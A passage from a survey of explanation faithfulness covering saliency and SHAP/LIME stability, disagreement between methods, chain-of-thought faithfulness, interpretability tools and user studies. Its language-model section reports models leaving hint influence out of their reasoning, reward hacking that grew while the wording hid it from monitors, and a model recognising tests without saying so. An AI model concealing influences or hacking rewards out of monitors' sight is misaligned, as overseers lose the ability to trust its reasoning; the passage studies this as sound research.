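Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at the maps, so the settings may favour plausibility over faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured stability and faithfulness on a network that reads handwritten digits. As the noise increased, the explanations became steadily more stable, but their error in predicting the model's behaviour first fell and then rose. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both stability and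 faithfulness. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that more smoothing also makes maps more stable when the training data vary, but moves them further from the original gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the fluctuations in the gradient were essentially meaningless. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the fluctuations reflect fine detail that the network uses. Both can be partly right, since the ripples in the example are real but never change the output by more than 0.01.

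Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much fine detail each method's maps contain and treated any difference from the plain gradient as an "explanation gap". SmoothGrad lowered this measure by 27% for a small image network but by only 6% for the much larger ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients hardly changed it. Two maps with a small gap can still look different, because they can contain equal amounts of detail in different places.

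### Small changes to the input

Models without gradients can have unstable explanations too. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel then grouped ages into three, five or ten bins and gave the unchanged model the midpoint of each person's bin instead of the exact age. For Kernel SHAP, this is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age, with the baseline ages shifted in the same way.

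Patel grouped people's ages in six ways and measured how each grouping changed the predictions for 120 people and the SHAP scores for age. Rerunning the software also changes the scores, so Patel compared each change with the changes from reruns. Depending on the grouping, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, the class stayed the same but the SHAP score for age changed more than it did in 95% of the reruns.

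These percentages make the explanations look less stable than they are, because Kernel SHAP's reruns barely differed. With the coarsest grouping, the median change in the age score was 59 times as large as the change between reruns, but only about two percentage points of predicted probability. With one of the finest groupings, the median change was less than a tenth of a point. The three highest-ranked features usually stayed the same, so a reader who only wants a shortlist of features would not notice the changes, though one who compares the exact scores might.

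### Random sampling and neighbourhood size

Software that samples at random gives slightly different scores each time it runs. In the loan model, the Shapley value of debt is 2, but any single order of adding the features gives either 1 or 3. An average over 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.1, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

In Patel's experiment, LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between reruns as Kernel SHAP's, measured as a share of the total. For four of the six groupings, the effect of grouping the ages was no larger than this noise. Anyone who compared a single LIME explanation from before the grouping with one from after could easily have mistaken the noise for an effect. The comparison between the methods is uneven, though, because Kernel SHAP ran the model about twelve times as often.

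Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested how far down LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings the order could be trusted. They gave both methods the same number of samples, took 50 cases from each of four datasets, and explained each case 50 times. They counted two features as reliably ordered if their scores from the 50 runs barely overlapped. For random forests, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Feature scores derived from the counterfactual program DiCE did worse than either.

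The set of top features can be more reliable than their order. On data about customers who leave a company, LIME's six highest-ranked features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, even though the order within the set was often uncertain. Two features that matter almost equally tend to swap places between runs, even when the method is faithful.

Taking more samples reduces this noise but doesn't determine how wide LIME's neighbourhood should be. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a result showing that a version of LIME for continuous data gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, on average, if it draws its variants from the same noise. The table for the rippled model therefore also shows the effect of LIME's neighbourhood width. At $x=0$, a width of 0.01 gives a slope of 1.61 and a width of 0.03 gives 1.01, and each slope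 is correct for its own neighbourhood.

LIME also has an easily overlooked default setting that sorts each numerical feature into quarters of the data, so a score for "debt" is a score for being in, say, the top quarter for debt. Patel switched this off for his main comparison. With it on, LIME's simple model matched the forest somewhat better (it explained 62% of the local variation instead of 55%), but its scores then measured the effect of being in an age group instead of the effect of a small change in age.

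### The choice of baseline

Methods that cover part of an image have to replace the hidden pixels with something, which plays the same role as a baseline. The reversed colour scale in *Feature salience* showed that this choice can matter. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) tested it more systematically by searching for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's original label when all the others are masked.

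For one photo of an ibex, four masking values produced four different sets of pixels. The network labelled all four "ibex", but none included any part of the animal. The researchers picked this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

They also took 150 images from each of three collections, explained three networks' predictions, and pasted the selected pixels onto plain backgrounds to see whether the predicted label stayed the same. No masking value was consistently best. For one network, using the lowest or highest pixel value gave similar results on two of the collections, but zero seemed to work best on the third. Their own method avoids choosing a value by switching off the parts of the network that respond to the hidden pixels. It did best or nearly best in these tests, but it needs access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional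 networks.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues began their study of disagreement between explanation methods by interviewing 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs. Twenty-four thought scores were not comparable across methods.

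The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures, which can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose one method ranks debt first, missed payments second and income third, and another swaps the first two. The methods agree on which features are in the top two but disagree on the position of each. The rank correlation is 0.5, and two of the three pairs of features are in the same order in both rankings.

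The team then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on predictions about criminal defendants, credit applicants, news articles and photos. They used enough samples to make random noise a minor factor.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Defendants (7 features) | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several of the defendants |
| News articles (words) | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same position |
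| Photos, divided into regions | LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photos, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. For the defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output changes as the input changes, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributed compared with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and calculate the same kind of quantity. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then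 comparing how they treat absent features.

Few practitioners seem to do this. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why, about a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that one explanation matched the person's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

More recent measurements of agreement between methods are mixed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but their rankings of those eight agreed only weakly. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two methods on a medical model and found that they agreed strongly about which signals mattered overall.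 For some of the high-ranking signals, such as the pulse, they agreed less about individual predictions.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that most methods agreed closely when models predicted numbers from databases of linked tables. But two methods that both estimate Shapley values sometimes disagreed, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate in those cases. This is more worrying than a disagreement between gradients and contributions, which are different quantities.

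Agreement between explanation methods doesn't establish that their explanations are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets engineers adjust the amount of disagreement. In a model trained this way, agreement between two methods is partly a result of the training and is poor evidence that either is faithful.

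People can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Galinkin notes that a designer who doesn't want to remove a model's bias can still offer explanations with whatever properties they like, so an explanation from someone with an interest in the outcome is weak evidence.

### When instability is a fault

A faithful explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, but many stability tests do not account for this. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a network misclassified about half of the copies of an image after slight random noise was added to them. Slightly more noise raised this to 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. A test that compared explanations across all these copies would mostly measure the network's sensitivity to noise.

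One proposed measure of stability compares explanations only for inputs that are close to the original and get a similar output, meaning that the network's raw score for its predicted class differs by at most $\delta$. A second network generates such images, and the stability score is the average distance between their explanations and the explanation of the original.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on digits, small photos and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. An older measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. For instance, it put Integrated Gradients last for the good photo network but fourth for the bad one. The new measure gave the same order for both, which the researchers take as a sign that it reflects the method rather than the network. SmoothGrad came second for stability on the digits but had the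 lowest faithfulness of all the methods.

The proposal removes only one source of confusion. The researchers deliberately chose a large $\delta$, which is 5 in their example images. A change of that size can alter the odds of a class by a factor of almost 150 if the scores for the other classes stay the same. A small $\delta$ would not fully solve the problem either, because a model can give similar outputs for two inputs but behave differently around them. The rippled model's outputs at 0 and 0.031 are close, so the measure would count the change in gradient as instability, even though the slope really falls from 2 to 0.

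Running the model again shows whether the gradient's instability matters. Adding 0.005 to $x$ raises the output by 0.0098 if $x$ starts at 0, but by only 0.0002 if it starts at 0.031. Someone interested in changes of that size should want different explanations for the two starting points. Adding 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1 from either point, so someone interested in larger changes should want nearly the same explanation for both. The gradient's instability is a fault for that person because it makes the explanations differ.

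Conti and colleagues describe three other measures, which divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the network's internal activations or in its output. Patel's reruns keep the input, model and settings the same, so any change in the explanation must come from the method. These reruns are also easy to do, and anyone who reports that an explanation is unstable could include them.

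In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure stability by how similar SHAP values are across texts with the same label. This is harder to justify, since one film review may be positive because of the acting and another because of the music, and faithful explanations of the two should differ. A model that relied on the same shortcut in every review might even score well. Their comparison of texts with paraphrases is closer to a test of stability, though they acknowledge that the score also reflects noise from SHAP itself.

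A stability score cannot show that an explanation is correct, because a method that gives everyone the same explanation is perfectly stable but useless. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising sensitivity alone would produce such a constant explanation, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own measure.

### Models trained to be robust

Engineers can make explanations more stable by changing the model, without smoothing the explanations afterwards. In adversarial training, they train a model on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, so that it learns to withstand such changes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* compared an ordinary digit-reading network with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's explanations were more stable and more faithful for every method tested.

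A likely reason is that this training discourages large changes in output when the input changes slightly, which tends to make the model less steep, with fewer sharp bends. But it doesn't guarantee stable gradients. The rippled model's output is steady under small input changes, yet its gradient swings between 0 and 2.

Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images also made gradient maps clearer, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead replaced the network's standard units, which have a sharp bend at zero, with rounded ones. This roughly halved their measure of fine detail in the plain gradient. With the rounded units, smoothing the gradients made little difference, so people could use the plain gradient and avoid the explanation gap.

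But a smoother network is a different model and may have learned different things from the data. A lender that refused an applicant can't explain the refusal with the gradients of a more robust model it trained later.

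## Tests of language models' stated reasoning and of tools that read their internals

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which can mislead readers in the same way as a persuasive heat map. Suppose a model refuses the loan applicant and writes that she has too much debt and too many missed payments. The explanation is plausible, but the model could have written the same text if something else in the prompt had caused the refusal. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and models trained to write long ones are called reasoning models. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reflects the change.

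### Adding a hint to the question

Suppose a language model accepts all 100 applications that a lender gives it. The lender then adds "A senior colleague thinks we should refuse" to each prompt. If 30 decisions change to refusals, the added line probably caused most of them. If the model's reasoning mentions the colleague in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 18 explanations might cite debt or missed payments, and everything they state about the applicants could be true.

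*CRoS* (2026) proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully. In an example it reports, seven models correctly answered 1 to a question about a number sequence, then switched to 0 when a hint pointed to 0. Most of them wrote a justification for 0 that didn't mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

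Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. The five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt were influential 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

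| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
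| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two procedures probably give such different results for the professor because they count different things. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on that opinion. If the reasoning mentions the opinion, states a plan to solve the problem independently and then argues for the professor's answer, the phrase search could count it when Claude Sonnet 4 would not.

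The choice of judge also changes which models look faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments and first by the other procedure. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), gives a third overall figure for the same cases, 74.4%, using the phrase search alone.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, gave the models scores from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. That doesn't show that the model had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judges used different criteria. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers might have changed on a second run even without one. In those cases, omitting the hint from the reasoning would have been correct.

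### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

Many reasoning models produce a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint. When the hint had influenced the model's answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

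An engineer who can read the reasoning would therefore notice many influences that a refused applicant, who sees only the answer, would miss. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, so the true share of cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint may be higher than 11.8%.

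### Unfaithful or just incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes, since any short account of a large computation has to omit something. When they ran the hint test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to those explanations.

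The first test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it. By this standard, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations were faithful in many settings, and up to 60% were in one. The second test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that the researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

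These results show that the stated reasoning often affects the answer, but it can do so and still mislead the reader. The colleague's remark might cause the model to write a one-sided argument about debt, which might then cause the refusal. The applicant would read the argument and never learn that she would have been accepted without the remark, which is what she most needs to know to contest the decision.

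Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint. With $k=16$, this reached almost 90% for one model when the hint was a professor's opinion, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more attempts made little difference. They take the increase for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. But if each explanation has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is already

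$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 0.81$$

The model can evidently mention the hint, but a person who receives one explanation still has a 90% chance of not seeing it mentioned.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A different test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted what each model would answer about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

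$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so explanations improved predictions for every model but left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

Some of this improvement could come from general medical or financial knowledge in the explanation. To check, the researchers also used explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model that wrote them, since another model's explanation should be just as plausible.

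Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because stronger models are harder to mislead. Young's test was still useful, since its hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The prediction test is limited because its predictors were language models rather than people, and because an explanation can improve predictions on average without describing how the model reached its answer.

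### A penalty on the wording

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so training rewarded the reasoning for how it looked. Taking shortcuts, also known as reward hacking, means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

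| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought that hacking fell by more than half, when it probably became more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed about the same. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though it is only one comparison.

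The example shows why reasoning with no sign of a problem can be weak evidence that there is no problem. If training discourages certain words, their absence may reflect the training and not the model's behaviour. The same can happen on a smaller scale when an engineer reruns an explanation until it looks sensible. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google as saying it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative.

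Reasoning can become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of the computation appears in the text, people who want to check it have to look inside the model.

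### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a model can respond to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations:

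1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations $a$ at one layer.
2. A second network, the encoder, converts each activation into strengths $f_j\ge 0$ for a long list of features.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat a=\sum_j f_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the combination of neurons that belongs to feature $j$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt activation accurate while using as little total feature strength as possible.
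5. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it most strongly.

A common way to express the goal in step 4 is to minimise

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has learned three features: "debt" at (1, 0), "income" at (0, 1) and "mortgage" at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) can be described exactly as "debt" at strength 0.6 plus "income" at 0.8, for a total of 1.4, or as "mortgage" at strength 1. The penalty favours the second description because its total is lower.

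That reading would be wrong if the text discussed debt and income separately and the model represented them separately, even though the rebuilt activation would be perfect. A second autoencoder that had learned only the first two features would also rebuild the activation perfectly, but its active features would be debt and income. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't establish which features the model uses.

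### Checking the features

The labels given to features can be wrong too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that researchers found features to be vaguer than they first seemed. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Someone who looks only at the text that activates the feature most strongly would miss this.

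The same overview reports that by 2024 and 2025, different teams had produced different maps of the same model. A feature may therefore depend partly on one team's choices or on a random starting point, though, as in the two-neuron example, the difference doesn't show that either map is useless. Training the autoencoder again on the same activations would show how many of the features reappear. Another check would be to reword a text slightly and see whether its features stay much the same, as they should if the model treats both versions alike.

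The features also generally failed to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks such as detecting lies. One such method, a linear probe, takes the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without some property and uses it to recognise that property elsewhere. Someone has to name the property before building a probe, so an autoencoder could still be useful for finding something nobody had thought of. But if the engineer already knows what to look for, an autoencoder takes more resources and can go wrong in more ways, so there should be a good reason to use one instead of a probe.

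An untrained network would be another good control, for the same reason as in the weight-scrambling tests of saliency maps. Even random weights produce different activations for different words, so an autoencoder could find a feature that responds to "mortgage" in a network that has learned nothing. If features from trained and untrained networks are equally easy to label, then being easy to label is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

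Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems. However, a June contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers may not need a second network to interpret a model. He thinks the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that this holds for roughly 90% of "neuron poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Studying neurons directly would avoid the errors that a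 second network introduces. But a neuron that is easy to label can still be labeled wrongly, so the labels would need the same checks. Experts disagree about how much the work changes. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls it an important update but warns that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with earlier estimates of 1.7%.

### Turning internal activity into text

Some newer tools describe activations in sentences instead of listing features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

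The researchers point out that this training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description might read "a loan applicant with high debt who lives in Leeds". If the debt is enough to rebuild the activation well, training may do little to remove Leeds, even if the model represents nothing about where she lives. Because a language model writes the description, the false detail would be as fluent as the true one.

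Still, there is evidence that the descriptions contain real information. They became more informative during training on three Claude models, and could show traits of a user, such as occupation, that the model could infer from context. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method also revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. They also found that AI agents given the tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that had deliberately been given a flaw.

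Tools that output single words have similar problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original averages measurements over many positions in a text, some so noisy that they corrupt the result. The new version gives the noisy positions little weight and filters out spurious words. In the researchers' tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning.

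By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had given less priority to explaining completely how models work, which had proved difficult. Lindsey describes turning models' internal activity into text as more tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in the monitors it runs on its models. However, the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

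A tool can be useful at that level of reliability if people treat its output as a lead. Suppose a reading of the loan model's activations mentions the senior colleague, but the written reasoning mentions only debt. The lender can delete the colleague's remark and run the application again. If the refusal becomes an acceptance, the reading has exposed an influence that the written reasoning left out, even if it missed others. If the reading doesn't mention the colleague, the remark may still have had an effect.

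## Experiments with people who use explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use if its reader misunderstands it or makes no better decisions with it. Some experiments test what people conclude from explanations, and others compare the decisions people make with and without them.

### Data scientists and planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 people who work with machine learning at a large technology company. Each explored US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to explain boosted trees, and six used an additive model, which shows a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had asked six other data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into the exercise.

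| Problem | How it appeared | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now | 10 of 11 |
| Too little to go on | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
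| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate jobs | 1 of 11 |

The scoring was lenient, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. The question about 1994 data also nearly revealed the problem. For the last four problems, participants had to spot something odd in the data or a chart, and they did so in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike at age 38, did not know why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense". Another trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available. The study had no group without explanation tools, so it doesn't show that the tools made people miss more problems.

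The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Both groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. Those with the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated it no less ready for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready.

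Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the scores in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood them completely. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. The nine people interviewed by Xuan and colleagues mostly understood what each explanation showed. When they wanted to know something it did not show, they inferred an answer from assumptions about how the explanation worked. Four used a feature's SHAP score to judge how changing the feature would affect the prediction. One reasoned that features with negative scores must have low values, so the applicant should raise them. But a feature can have a positive score even though raising it lowers the output, as in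 the earlier model $x(1.5-x)$.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because users need to know hidden details of the method to tell which conclusions are valid. Extra explanations had not reliably corrected these mistakes, so they built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation on the screen can't answer their question, then shows them one that can.

In an online experiment, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves (which plot the output as one feature varies) for two credit applicants. One group saw only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

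| Help before the test | Correct on those six, SHAP | Correct on those six, ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used a chatbot also scored higher on the other four questions, where their scores would have fallen if they had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. With SHAP, for example, accuracy on those questions was 67.6% with the explanation alone and 80.4% with the full chatbot. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, and everyone took the test immediately afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore reflect extra practice, and some may fade.

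The three groups' ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly. A team that relied on such ratings would not have known that people shown only an ICE curve were wrong on more than 80% of the questions that can't be answered from such a curve.

### Better understanding and lower trust

A clearer explanation can make people trust a model less, which is sometimes the right response. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, about a model that recommended loans. The original model favoured men. In a test, it recommended loans for 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women.

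In the first part of the study, each participant saw one of six visualisations of this model's decisions. Two were SHAP charts, one came from LIME, one was a table of scores from a program called ELI5, one gave if-then rules from a program called Anchors, and one showed curves like ICE curves. The researchers used the same scores and order of features throughout, so they were comparing ways of displaying explanations rather than ways of calculating them. The examples included a man and a woman who differed only in gender but got different decisions.

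People understood the LIME display best and the rules and curves worst. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a weak correlation of −0.28), apparently because they noticed its bias. After the researchers accounted for how biased people thought the model was, understanding had no clear effect on trust.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the curves because one question asked which feature had the most predictive power. Xuan and colleagues treat this as something a reader can't tell from an ICE curve. Kaufman and colleagues had taught participants to estimate it from how far each curve moved, but they acknowledge that such curves are not designed to show it.

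Three experiments tested for cause and effect by changing the display or the model. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add exact values to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a more complex display for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

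Trust responded appropriately to the first two changes. It fell when people could see a biased model more clearly and rose when the model became fairer. In the third experiment, trust rose although the model was just as biased. A lender that judged explanations by customers' trust in its model would therefore have a reason to choose the more confusing display. People also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan.

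The bias was probably easier to spot than most because the model used only five features, one of which was sex. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it used sex and age as inputs.

### Case reviews by fraud analysts and others

People can understand a model and still make poor decisions with it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* examined decisions directly, with 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases involving credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. Each screen showed the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Each chart used one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they treat absent features. Participants decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence.

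No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose, most with the conditional version, which multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58.

However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, the results are compatible with an accuracy of about 73% to 85% with the conditional version. The researchers' warning about over-reliance is reasonable given their results, but higher confidence doesn't by itself show that people accepted more wrong advice.

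The researchers also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. None of the measures was positively associated with either. Shapley values with a baseline of zero did best in a test that removed the top-ranked features, but participants found them the least clear of the eight versions. People were less confident when a few features accounted for most of the total score, although designers often assume that such explanations are easier to use.

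The measures can still be useful, because a faithful explanation can be hard to read. But a developer can't use them to predict how people will respond.

### Accepting wrong advice

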